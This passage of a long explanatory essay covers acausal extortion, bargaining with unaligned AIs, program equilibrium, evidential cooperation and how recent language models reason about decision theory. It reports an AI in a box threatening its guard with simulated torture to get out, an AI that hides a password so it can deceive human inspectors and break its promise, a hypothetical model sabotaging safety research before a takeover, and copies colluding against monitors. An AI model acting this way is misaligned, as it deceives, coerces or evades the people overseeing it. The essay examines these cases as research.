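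The asymmetry does weaken the many-AIs objection, though. Being unsure whether the incentive favours helping or not helping doesn't make it exactly zero, and if the punishment is terrible enough, even a slight tilt towards helping could outweigh the sacrifice. The objection is therefore not enough by itself. It works best together with the point that no AI gains from carrying out a threat when people can't tell whether it is real, which makes any such punishment very unlikely.

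Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about whether acausal trade is feasible, writes in *Acausal normalcy* that he believes no idea about acausal trade remains very dangerous to know after clear and careful reasoning. He expects advanced civilisations that model one another to form something like a society, with norms, and he thinks it is a mistake to fixate on a deal with one imagined partner who might treat you badly. This picture is speculative, but it gives people no more reason to expect extortion than to expect rules against it.

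### A version with no bargain

*(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* sets out a version of the argument that doesn't need the AI to influence anyone in its past. Suppose some people create simulations of people who are deciding whether to create such simulations, and make the simulated people suffer if they decide not to. If you are making this decision, you might be one of the simulated people. Refusing to be blackmailed doesn't help, because you are in a world where one choice is punished and nobody is trying to make a deal with you.

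The post then argues that you may well be in such a world. It relies on the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of the set of all observers. Perhaps one person in 10,000 ever considers this question in the ordinary world, but nearly everyone does in a universe full of these simulations. You are therefore about 10,000 times as likely to be considering it if the simulations exist.

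This only multiplies the odds you started with. If you had put the chance of such a universe at one in a billion, it is now one in 100,000. If you had started at one in 10,000, it is now about even. There is little reason for the starting figure to be high. An unsimulated person gains nothing by creating these simulations. She would do it only because she feared that she was simulated herself, and that fear is reasonable only if enough other people have already acted on it. Matolcsi's simulators, by contrast, would have a purpose of their own, to save people's lives.

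The factor of 10,000 applies equally to a universe full of simulated people who suffer if they answer *yes*, so it doesn't show which answer is safer, and the problem of the many possible AIs returns. The post admits that the same reasoning would favour any theory on which most observers are having exactly your present thoughts, and its author came to doubt the method in the comments. On another way of counting observers, your having this thought is no evidence for the simulations, because exactly one observer is you whether or not they exist. The argument therefore depends on a method of counting that philosophers dispute and on a motive that hardly anybody has.

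### Threats from an AI that exists

An AI that already exists could make a similar threat directly. A commenter on Bensinger's post imagines an AI whose makers have confined it to a computer. It tells the person guarding it that unless she lets it out, it will create and torture billions of simulations of her, and that she may already be one of them. This is ordinary extortion, because the AI can speak to her and see what she does.

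The guard is in a much better position than people who worry about an AI that nobody has built. If she is one of the simulations, she has no real AI to release. If she isn't, her colleagues can check whether the AI has enough computing power to do what it says, and they can switch it off. An AI that expected her to refuse would also have no reason to make the threat. It might still try if it thought she had never heard the argument and would panic, so knowing about the basilisk could help her.

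Extortion may be a more serious danger between AIs than between AIs and humans. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but is "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop advanced AI. Humans are safe largely because they can't tell a real punisher from a bluffer, but an AI that could read another AI's code might be able to tell the difference.

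## Bargains in which people must predict the AI

People can ignore Roko's AI because they can't tell a real punisher from a bluffer, but the same ignorance makes it hard to strike a good bargain with an AI. Some people hope that a superintelligence would repay humanity for creating it or letting it out, perhaps by leaving us a few of the stars it could reach. They reason that agents who keep bargains do better than agents who don't, and that a superintelligence would know this.

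Two followers of a logical decision theory can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which seems to support the hope that humans and AIs could do the same. Wei Dai thinks some of Yudkowsky's early comments encouraged people to expect this. Yudkowsky now says he expects advanced agents that follow such theories to coordinate well with each other, but not with humans.

### Why a released AI would break its word

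Soares argued against this hope in 2022. He imagines an AI that wants only paperclips, and people who have confined it to a computer. They offer to let it out if it will later give them half of the universe it can reach. For the sake of argument, he assumes that it can't manipulate them or break out, though he thinks a real superintelligence would easily do so.

The people examine the AI and understand some of what they find. They estimate a 50 percent chance that it will keep its side of the deal, so on average they expect to get a quarter of the universe. They expect less from the next AI somebody builds, so they let this one out.

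Much later, the AI controls everything and has to decide whether to keep its side of the bargain. If it follows a logical decision theory, its choice depends on whether people would have kept it confined if it were going to betray them. They wouldn't have, because they were guessing, and many treacherous AIs would have looked the same to them and been given the same 50 percent. The AI therefore loses nothing by betraying them and gets twice as many paperclips. Its decision theory gives it no more reason to keep the bargain than to leave Omicron's thousand dollars behind.

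The AI would have a reason to keep the bargain if people could see whether its future self would do so, and released it only in that case. An honest AI would then want people to understand it. But any AI would gain even more by appearing honest and then keeping everything for itself, so people can't rely on arguments that a deceptive AI could also make. Soares imagines an AI that hides the password "potato" in an obscure part of its mind and cooperates only with those who understand it well enough to find the password. The AI deals honestly with an alien superintelligence that finds the password, but betrays the humans, who understand most of its mind and like what they see but miss the password.

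Yudkowsky and Soares return to the problem in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a laboratory that has one AI while a reckless competitor is two months from finishing another, which would kill everyone and destroy the first AI. The laboratory and its AI would both gain from a deal, and the AI might be able to bind itself to keep it. But people couldn't tell whether the AI had done so, was lying, or was sincerely mistaken about what it would become.

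The AI can be compared to a used-car salesman. A working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and he wants $8,000, so buying makes sense only if you are more than 80 percent sure that the car works. If he can see that you know nothing about cars, he will bring out a broken one, though he may still deal honestly with mechanics.

### How well people must tell AIs apart

Suppose the AI gets nothing unless people release it, and count everything it could win as 1. Let f be the fraction it has promised to hand over. Let k be the chance that people release it if it would keep its word, and t the chance that they release it if it would betray them. Keeping its word is worth (1 − f) × k to the AI, and betrayal is worth t, so it does better by keeping its word when

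(1 − f) × k > t

This is the same as k − t > f × k. The left side is how much people's decision depends on the AI's policy, and the right side is what the AI expects to give up. The condition therefore has the same form as the conditions for repaying past helpers and carrying out threats.

The table shows how much people can ask for if they would release a traitor 40 percent of the time.

| Fraction promised | How many times as often people must release a keeper as a traitor | Chance of releasing a keeper must exceed |
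|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 80% |
| 1/10 | 1.11 | 44.4% |
| 1/100 | 1.01 | 40.4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.001 | 40.04% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.000001 | 40.00004% |

If people would release a traitor 95 percent of the time (t = 0.95), the AI has no reason to hand over more than 5 percent, even if they would always release an honest AI (k = 1). Soares expects real institutions to release whatever they have because competitors are close behind. In that case k and t are both 1, and people can't get anything by bargaining.

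### Asking for very little

The bottom rows of the table look encouraging. A single star is only about one part in 40 billion trillion of the resources an AI could reach, and people are surely at least that much more likely to release an honest AI than a treacherous one.

Soares replies that each AI cares whether people would have noticed a difference in its own plans, even though people may well be better than chance at distinguishing good AIs from bad ones in general. The AI can investigate this afterwards by studying what people examined and even scanning their brains. If they looked in the wrong place, it can become almost certain that they would have released it whatever its plans were. Soares thinks a superintelligence with a star at stake could become that confident.

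But a logical decision theorist might choose its policy before it knows how well people will inspect it. Suppose people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking in the right place. If they do, they see whether the AI would pay them, and release it only if it would. Otherwise they learn nothing and release it 40 percent of the time. The AI's best policy is to pay only if they looked in the right place. It is then released as often as an AI that always pays, but it pays only about once in every 400 releases.

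People who do look in the right place could refuse to release any AI that wouldn't also hand over the fraction they ask for to less competent inspectors, just as some of Soares's imagined players cooperate only with those who would cooperate with a rock. With these numbers, always handing it over is then the AI's best policy as long as the fraction is below about a quarter of one percent. Asking for little therefore helps only if people have a real chance of reading the AI's whole policy. If that chance is smaller than one in 40 billion trillion, as Soares suspects, they can't bargain even for a single star.

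Greenblatt agrees with Soares that decision theory won't get people a large share of the universe. But he thinks Soares focuses too much on whether people could get half of it, when the serious question is whether an unaligned AI would use a tiny fraction of it for what living people want. Greenblatt thinks it fairly likely that an AI would use between a millionth and a trillionth of the universe this way.

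When the AI has to give up this little, many motives could be enough, such as a slight liking for humans or a slight hope of reward from people running a simulation. An AI that gains little from its last few stars would also give one up more readily. None of these motives requires people to have predicted the AI, so they are reasons to hope it will act out of kindness or for an outside reward, rather than to honour a bargain. Greenblatt also warns that an AI willing to give up this much might still kill hundreds of millions of people while fighting for control or racing other AIs.

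### Why bargain if you can verify?

Soares argues that people who could verify such a promise wouldn't need it, because they would already have solved most of the problem of building an AI that wants what they want. They would have to find out whether the AI will hand over their half of the universe and what it intends to do with that half. Even a request for diamonds could go wrong if the AI's concept of a diamond differs from ours, and what people really want is much harder to specify. They would also have to confirm that no hidden part of the AI could later overrule the promise.

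People could also get a better deal. Soares suggests storing the paperclip AI on a disk unless it writes the code for a second AI that people can verify would spend 0.1 percent of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humanity wants. If people can check the first AI's promise, they should also be able to check the second AI's intentions, and they would get 99.9 percent of the universe instead of 50 percent.

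This is convincing when people ask for half the universe, because they would then need to be very good at spotting traitors. It is less convincing for small requests. Inspectors who only occasionally detect betrayal might still give an AI a reason to hand over a thousandth of the universe, but they would be foolish to trust a new AI with everything based on the same inspection.

Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, thinks partial verification could work. He gives only a 2 to 3 percent chance that the first human-level AI will rapidly improve itself beyond human understanding, and thinks confining an AI is easier than Soares does. He also expects researchers to learn how to get truthful answers from an AI to at least some questions about what it knows. That would help people release only AIs that intend to keep their side of the bargain.

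If he is right about the pace of progress, people would have more time to study each AI. But even a truthful AI can only tell them what it now expects to do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the If Anyone Builds It website that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made when they were four, and a superintelligence might likewise not feel bound by promises its earlier self made.

Noosphere89 also argues that the universe is probably infinite, so there are infinitely many humans and infinitely many unaligned AIs, and they should split everything equally. This doesn't follow, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value and so gives no reason to prefer an equal split to any other. A commenter suggests weighting the two groups instead, which could leave them with very unequal bargaining power.

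### Looking for an honourable AI

People might not need to give an AI an incentive to keep a bargain if they could find one that values keeping its word. *Honorable AI* sketches a plan in which people find an AI of roughly human ability that would keep a promise even in extreme situations, and that could carefully make itself capable enough to take over the world. They tell it the truth about their predicament and make a deal with it. Such an AI would keep its side of the deal even if people had only guessed that it would when they released it.

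Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce this kind of honour. They suggest that humans evolved a general distaste for cheating because a good reputation is usually useful and evolution couldn't easily limit the distaste to the cases where it is. Training would probably take a different shortcut. Human honour also doesn't always survive a large difference in power. Europeans, for example, broke treaties with Native Americans. People would still have to recognise an honourable AI and predict that it would stay honourable as it grew, so the plan doesn't remove the need for prediction.

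### Whether good bargainers win

The original hope depended on the assumption that agents who keep bargains do better, and that capable AIs will therefore keep them. DiGiovanni disputes this in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He is sympathetic to one-boxing but sees no clear reason why one-boxers should end up with more resources. A follower of CDT can commit in advance, for example by submitting a program that cooperates only if the other player's program is identical. Some methods of training AIs by reward even produce behaviour like CDT's in Newcomb-like problems.

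An AI can therefore make a binding bargain without a logical decision theory, as long as it can bind itself before people release it and let them see that it has. People still have to inspect the AI even if they know which decision theory it follows.

DiGiovanni also warns that parties who could all gain from a deal may still fail to agree on its terms. Yudkowsky's way of discouraging unfair demands in the ultimatum game works if the other side adjusts its demand to your policy, but it may have committed itself to a larger demand so that you couldn't influence it. Soares assumes in his story that people get half of the universe, but they might have to settle for much less.

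Competition between AIs could reduce people's share further. A commenter on Soares's post imagines that people demand half the universe from an AI that wants paperclips, while the next AI in line wants staples. The first AI could let people reject it if the second promised to turn three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and a quarter into staples. If the two AIs could trust each other, both would gain and people would get nothing.

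### Deals with AIs that are still weak

Most recent proposals avoid bargaining with a superintelligence. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, from June 2025, concerns AIs that have less than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future. It describes a hypothetical AI, CoCo-Q, that has automated software engineering at a leading laboratory by March 2028. CoCo-Q has its own goals but is too weak to take over, so it mostly does its job while sabotaging safety research. The laboratory never finds out, and in December it deploys a more capable AI, CoCo-R, which eventually takes over.

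CoCo-Q would also have had reason to fear CoCo-R, which might not share its goals. In return for payment, CoCo-Q could have shown people that it was unaligned, stopped its sabotage, and told them about security flaws. People can check some of these things while the AI is still in their power, so they don't need to predict what a superintelligence will do after it has escaped, though the AI has to predict whether people will pay.

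Influencing that prediction can require a large offer. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood, considers a sincere offer of half of all future resources. He supposes that humanity has a 50 percent chance of keeping the promise, and that the AI halves this figure because it can't fully trust what it sees. The offer is then worth 12.5 percent of the future to the AI, enough to dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10 percent chance of success. Finnveden hesitates to recommend giving up that much for such a small benefit.

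He is more optimistic when AIs have different goals and don't trust each other, because each may do better with people than with the other AIs. He thinks an AI that would be satisfied with a millionth of the universe might well get it without a promise, since it would be enough for one person in 1,000 to feel grateful and give it a thousandth of their resources. He also roughly estimates that if an AI company promised 10 percent of its shares to AIs that help, the risk of takeover might fall by about one hundredth, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point given his own view of the risk.

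*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts what people might buy from an AI by how easily they can check it. Evidence that the AI is unaligned is usually the easiest to check. For instance, the AI might reveal an innocent-looking prompt that makes other copies of it misbehave. Safety research is harder, since people may not know for years whether it was any good. A promise not to take over is the one people would most like an AI to keep, but Soares's problem applies to it again. The promise is hard to check until much later, so the taxonomy rates it as the least valuable purchase.

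An unaligned AI might also refuse to negotiate, because doing so would reveal that it is unaligned. The taxonomy suggests telling every AI to negotiate as if it were unaligned, so that willingness to negotiate doesn't show whether an AI is aligned.

### Giving AIs something to rely on

An AI can't sue anyone who cheats it, because it is not a legal person. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the interests of AIs. A laboratory would pay the foundation, which would spend the money as the AI wished, as long as this did no harm. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the bargain. Under this arrangement, the AI would have to rely more on the trustees than on the laboratory.

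*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further and proposes corporations run by AIs, which it calls A-corps. These could own property and trade openly, so AIs would have less reason to acquire resources in secret. Courts could confiscate the assets of an A-corp that misbehaved. But an AI might behave well only until it had gathered enough resources to turn on people. The threat of confiscation deters an AI only while the courts have more power than it does, so the scheme suits the weak AIs in these proposals much better than Soares's superintelligence.

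An AI might expect judges to side with humans in a case without precedent. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) therefore suggests adding personal promises from several people to the legal contract. This makes sense if the AI trusts those people more than it trusts the courts. But neither they nor a laboratory can bind governments or the people who will control most resources in the distant future.

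### Becoming believable

The AI also has to believe that the offer is real. Researchers often put AIs in invented situations to see how they behave, so an AI offered money for a confession may reasonably suspect a test. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden suggests that companies never deceive AIs about deals, and that they choose a special string of text and never lie to an AI when that string is present. He also suggests that they compensate any AI that harms its own interests by helping people, especially if they had deceived it.

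Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* turns these suggestions into rules that a company could adopt. The company would put its most important statements between special tags, stop users from typing the tags, and publish a quarterly report on whether it had followed the policy. It would also save its deployed models so that it could compensate them later. The policy allows exceptions. For example, training text may contain false statements between the tags, because the AI should see honest discussions of how people use the tags.

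A company could fake all of this, since it controls what its AI reads. Finnveden argues that an easily fooled AI is probably not very dangerous, while one that could plausibly take over would be better at recognising fakes. If keeping a small promise is easier than forging convincing evidence of it, such an AI has some reason to believe the promise.

People have not always tried to be trustworthy when bargaining with AIs. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if users promised it $2,000, and some users made the promise without intending to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think it was wrong to make such false promises, even though they expect a superintelligence to break its own promises.

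Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on AI welfare at Anthropic, tested whether Claude 3 Opus would stop deceiving experimenters about tasks it disliked if it could object openly. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and they donated the money. But offering money had no more effect than offering a chance to take its objections to Fish, so the experiment is better evidence that Claude would use a channel for complaints than that money would change its behavior.

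Payment could also backfire. An AI that expects $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its own scheming might scheme to sell the evidence.

Anthropic has made some promises to its models without asking for anything in return. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic's November 2025 commitment to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The company also promised to interview models before retiring them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview process and for more help for users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then created a standard process and published a page of guidance for those users.

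Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to paying subscribers and gave it a newsletter for weekly essays. These promises cost little compared with a share of the company, let alone of the universe. A later AI could learn from them that Anthropic keeps cheap promises, but much less about whether it would keep an expensive one.

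## Cooperation between AIs that model each other

People have trouble bargaining with a superintelligence because they can't predict what it will do. Two AIs might avoid this problem by exchanging source code, since each might be able to work out from the other's code how it will act. Newcomb's problem stipulates one reliable predictor, but in this case both parties could actually be reliable predictors.

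### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a prisoner's dilemma in which each player is a program that reads its opponent's code before choosing. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 for you, 2 for the opponent | 0 for you, 3 for the opponent |
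| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for the opponent | 1 for you, 1 for the opponent |

Tennenholtz considered a simple program, IsMeBot, that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If you know your program will face IsMeBot, your best choice is to submit IsMeBot too. You then get 2, while any other program would get you at most 1. Tennenholtz calls this pair of programs a program equilibrium, because neither programmer could do better by submitting something else. But if one programmer adds so much as a comment to her copy, the two programs are no longer identical and both defect.

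A programmer who follows CDT can submit IsMeBot too, since her code causes the opponent's move. But a program that deliberates after the opponent has read its code is in the same position as Newcomb's chooser. Critch concludes that CDT can't properly describe such contests.

### FairBot

FairBot searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so its choice depends on what the opponent will do rather than on how the opponent's code is written. If the opponent always cooperates, there is a very short proof. If the opponent always defects, there is no proof, as long as the proof system never proves anything false, so nobody can exploit FairBot.

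Two FairBots cooperate with each other if k, the limit on their search for a proof, is large enough. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that both will search until they reach the limit and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

The explanation is a result in logic, Löb's theorem. It states that if a proof system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can also prove p. Let p be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. Leaving aside the limit on length, the argument is:

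1. Suppose there is a proof of p.
2. Each FairBot would find it, learn that its opponent cooperates, and therefore cooperate.
3. So if p is provable, p is true. This follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove p itself. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

Step 1 is only a supposition, and Löb's theorem turns the conditional statement in step 3 into a proof, so neither program has to rely on an unproven assumption.

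Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Earlier work on such agents, by Bárász and colleagues and by LaVictoire and colleagues in 2014, concerned idealised agents that no computer could run. Critch proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose a proof system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. When p(k) is the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate, it follows that they cooperate once k is large enough.

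The result also covers programs with different source code, even if they are written in different programming languages. It applies to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate, as long as each allows itself long enough proofs and searches further when the opponent's code is longer.

FairBot doesn't always get the highest payoff it could, though, because it cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody. A logical decision theorist would defect against those programs, since they would cooperate whatever she did.

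### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem is proved, but it applies only if each program has its opponent's real code. An AI that could display a friendly program and run a different one would get a payoff of 3 while its opponent got 0.

The programs also need enough computing power. Critch measures the effort of a search by the length of the proofs, not the time needed to find them. In a language with 64 symbols, there are about 10^180 possible texts of 100 characters, so no computer could try them all. A program would need a way to narrow the search, which Löb's argument might provide.

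Finally, the code has to be simple enough to prove things about. FairBot is a few lines long, while a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Testing such a model and guessing that it will cooperate is much easier than proving that it will. Two AIs might avoid this difficulty if each wrote a short program to act on its behalf and let the other inspect that program.

Even when all of this holds, the AIs may not cooperate. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither programmer can gain by changing only her own program.

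### Parties with no contact

Cooperation might be possible even between parties who can't exchange code or messages. In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter proposed "superrationality", in which you assume that the other players will reason as you do, and follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. He illustrated it with a game for twenty people who can't communicate. Each may ask for a billion dollars, but the prize is paid only if exactly one person asks. There is no penalty for asking, so players who reason in the ordinary way all ask, and nobody wins. Superrational players each ask with a probability of one in twenty. Somebody then wins with a probability of 38 percent, and each player has nearly a 2 percent chance of winning.

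Acausal trade extends the idea to parties that have different goals and may not think alike. Suppose two AIs are too far apart to exchange signals. One wants statues but has little stone and plenty of water, and the other wants forests but has little water and plenty of stone. The first might plant forests and the second carve statues, because each predicts that the other will cooperate only if it does too. Backing out at the last moment doesn't help, because a sufficiently good predictor would have foreseen it.

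This requires each AI to know a lot about the other. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires less. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) explains that the universe is probably large enough to contain a vast number of civilisations that can never affect one another. Some of their members probably make decisions much as you do. If you give some weight to other people's goals, that is evidence that they give some weight to yours. This correlation is enough reason for a follower of EDT to cooperate without anyone simulating anyone else, but a follower of CDT sees no reason to do so.

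### When cooperation at a distance pays

Suppose there are two goals, and let q be your probability that a randomly chosen agent elsewhere has the goal you don't. In Treutlein's model, a compromise benefits you if

q × gain > (1 − q) × loss

The gain is what you get when an agent with the other goal starts to compromise, and the loss is what you give up when an agent with your goal does. You have to count this loss because your choice is also evidence about the agents who share your goal. The resources you give up in your own part of the universe hardly matter, because there are so many other agents.

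Suppose each agent has 100 units of resources, and spending r units on a goal produces √r units of value. An agent who spends everything on her own goal produces 10 units of value for it. If she splits her resources evenly, she produces 7.07 for each goal, so the loss is 2.93 and the gain is 7.07. An even split therefore beats no cooperation when q is above 29 percent. If q is lower, the parties can still benefit by giving away less. The table shows the best equal exchange when agents with either goal have the same q.

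| Chance that another agent has the other goal (q) | Share of resources each gives away | Improvement over not cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

When q falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the improvement shrinks by a factor of more than a hundred. Treutlein, following Stuart Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease" because you expect to meet fewer partners and each one gives you less. The improvement shrinks more slowly if returns diminish faster, for example if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

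### Unlike minds and lopsided deals

The example assumes that your choice is equally good evidence about everyone, but it is probably better evidence about agents who resemble you, and those agents are more likely to share your goal. Suppose q is one half, all the agents with your goal choose as you do, and your choice correlates with the other agents' choices with strength d. An even split is then worthwhile only if d × 7.07 is more than 2.93, which requires d to be above 0.41. Giving away 1 percent is worthwhile if d is above 0.05. Dissimilar agents might therefore exchange small favours even when large ones would make no sense.

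You also have to guess what the others want. If you and they are each wrong about half of the other's values, each side wastes half of its gifts, and the required correlation doubles, to 0.83 for the even split. A superintelligence might improve its guesses by simulating how civilisations develop, but people have only one known civilisation to base theirs on.

Parties who correlate strongly and know each other's goals may still not agree on terms. Suppose q is one half, and agents with your goal give away 50 percent while agents with the other goal give away only 10 percent. Compared with not cooperating, you are 2 percent better off and they are 66 percent better off. Treutlein analyses such cases using Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about what everyone will do under which each party's act has the best expected result, given that the party does it. He proves that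 any outcome that makes some parties better off than in their usual equilibrium, and none worse off, can be a dependency equilibrium. So the theory allows both the lopsided deal and the fair one, and parties who can't talk must settle on the same one.

Treutlein suggests the parties might all settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains. But gains are measured against what would have happened without a deal, and parties who never negotiate have no obvious way to agree on what that is. He also shows that some parties can sometimes do better by leaving the general compromise and making one among themselves.

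### Races to commit first

If several deals are possible, each party has an incentive to rule out the ones it doesn't like. Suppose two AIs can share 10 units if their demands add up to no more than 10, and otherwise get nothing. If one has already bound itself to demand 8, the other does best by demanding 2. Each therefore wants to commit first, and if both commit to 8, neither gets anything.

AIs that model each other can have such a race without ever meeting. Acting first then matters less than settling on a demand without waiting to work out the other AI's. An AI that carefully models its opponent may discover that the opponent is committed to demanding 8, and end up worse off than if it hadn't looked. This encourages AIs to commit before they have thought much, which is an alarming incentive for a powerful system. Yudkowsky's answer to unfair demands in the ultimatum game doesn't help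 against an opponent that has already committed, and the two AIs may also have different ideas of fairness.

### Whether people could take part

People have no source code to show, so they can't do what FairBot does unless they write a program to act for them. They also know too little about any future AI to take part in acausal trade that depends on detailed models, and the same ignorance makes them poor targets for acausal extortion.

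ECL is more promising, because it needs only a correlation between choices. People's choices could be correlated with those of beings on distant planets who are much like them. A person's choice might also be some evidence of what an AI would choose. AIs learn from human writing, including the arguments for this sort of cooperation, so an argument that persuades a thoughtful person to share might also persuade an AI.

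However, a person today decides whether to be generous to AIs without knowing who will control the future, while an AI that has taken over already knows. If it has also read records of what people did, EDT gives it no reason to repay them, as with the AI that looks up who helped to create it. It could still treat its choice as evidence about people elsewhere whose records it hasn't seen. Whether it does so probably depends much more on its training and goals than on anything that also influences a person living today.

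Suppose you think an AI would be 30 percent likely to share with people if you favour sharing with AIs, and 29 percent likely if you don't. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the AI's gift is worth more than 100 times what you give up. A superintelligence might control enough resources to give that much, but even a difference of one percentage point seems optimistic. People are too opaque and too limited for acausal trade that depends on detailed prediction. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) doesn't need such prediction, but it relies on a correlation between people's decisions and AIs' decisions that is probably tiny.

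### Which theory current models favour

Oesterheld and colleagues linked one-boxing to capability in 2024 using DTBench, a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. It now has 407 questions with correct answers, such as what CDT recommends in a particular case, and 130 that ask for the model's own view. Random guessing scores 40 percent on the first kind, according to Epoch AI. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98 percent for Claude Fable 5. The best models can therefore reliably identify what the theories recommend.

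They also still lean away from CDT. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the company's recent models agree more with EDT the better they understand decision theory, and that a given model agrees with EDT more often when it has more computing time. The trend is much tighter among Anthropic's models than among OpenAI's, so it may partly result from how each company trains its models.

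However, "agreeing with EDT" may be the wrong description. In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, people who worked on the dataset explain that EDT and FDT recommend the same answer to nearly all of its questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly considered what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it chose that answer in 10 of them.

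One of the 12 was a problem called XOR blackmail. A perfect predictor knows whether a scandal that would cost you $150 million is coming. It sends you a letter demanding $100 million in just two cases: if there is no scandal and you will pay, or if there is a scandal and you will refuse. A follower of EDT who receives the letter pays, because paying is evidence that there is no scandal. Followers of CDT and FDT refuse, because paying can't prevent one. Mythos 5 refused too, but it named the paper the problem comes from and the answer the paper defends, so it may have been repeating what it had read or giving the answer it thought the testers wanted.

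Claude Opus 4.7 fits the FDT explanation less well. According to the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, there were 17 suitable questions on which it didn't consistently choose EDT's answer, and on 13 of these FDT recommends the same answer as EDT. So most of its departures from EDT were also departures from FDT.

Anthropic runs these tests because models that favour EDT might cooperate with their own copies without communicating. That could make it risky to use one copy to monitor another, but it might also make such models easier for others to cooperate with.

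### How models treat a similar opponent

A model's views on decision theory may not match how it acts. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The researchers told each model how similar it was to its opponent, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected.

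Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. They switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at 80 percent similarity, but never at 100 percent. GPT-4o's choices were inconsistent throughout.

Many of the models treated the score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice, and then had to decide what it would do otherwise. Suppose the score is X, written as a fraction, and the payoffs are those in Critch's example. If the opponent defects whenever it isn't copying you, cooperating is worth 2X and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when X is above 50 percent. If it instead does the opposite of what you do, defecting is worth X + 3(1 − X), and the threshold rises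 to 75 percent. Most models that reasoned this way made the first assumption. Selfishness seems to explain much of the cooperation, since the models nearly always mentioned their own payoff in their written reasoning and seldom mentioned the total for both players.

The source of the score had little effect on how often the models cooperated. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that it came from a test of moral dilemmas, personality or scientific knowledge, or from a series of random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that the random scores meant nothing, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 percent. Anyone could therefore exploit such models by inventing a high score.

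The models also overestimated their similarity when they judged it themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, their answers differed so much that they defected almost every time when similarity scores were based on actual agreement. The average payoff was 1.02, where each model gets 1 if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. When the models read each other's answers and explanations and estimated the similarity themselves, the average rose to 1.62. They did better because they all made the same mistake, but a model that recognized it could have taken advantage of the others.

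### What training by reward teaches

Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding some of its behaviour, can push it towards CDT. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result by James Bell and colleagues about systems that learn the value of each action from experience. In Newcomb-like problems, these systems can settle only on a policy that looks best while they are following it, and sometimes they never settle.

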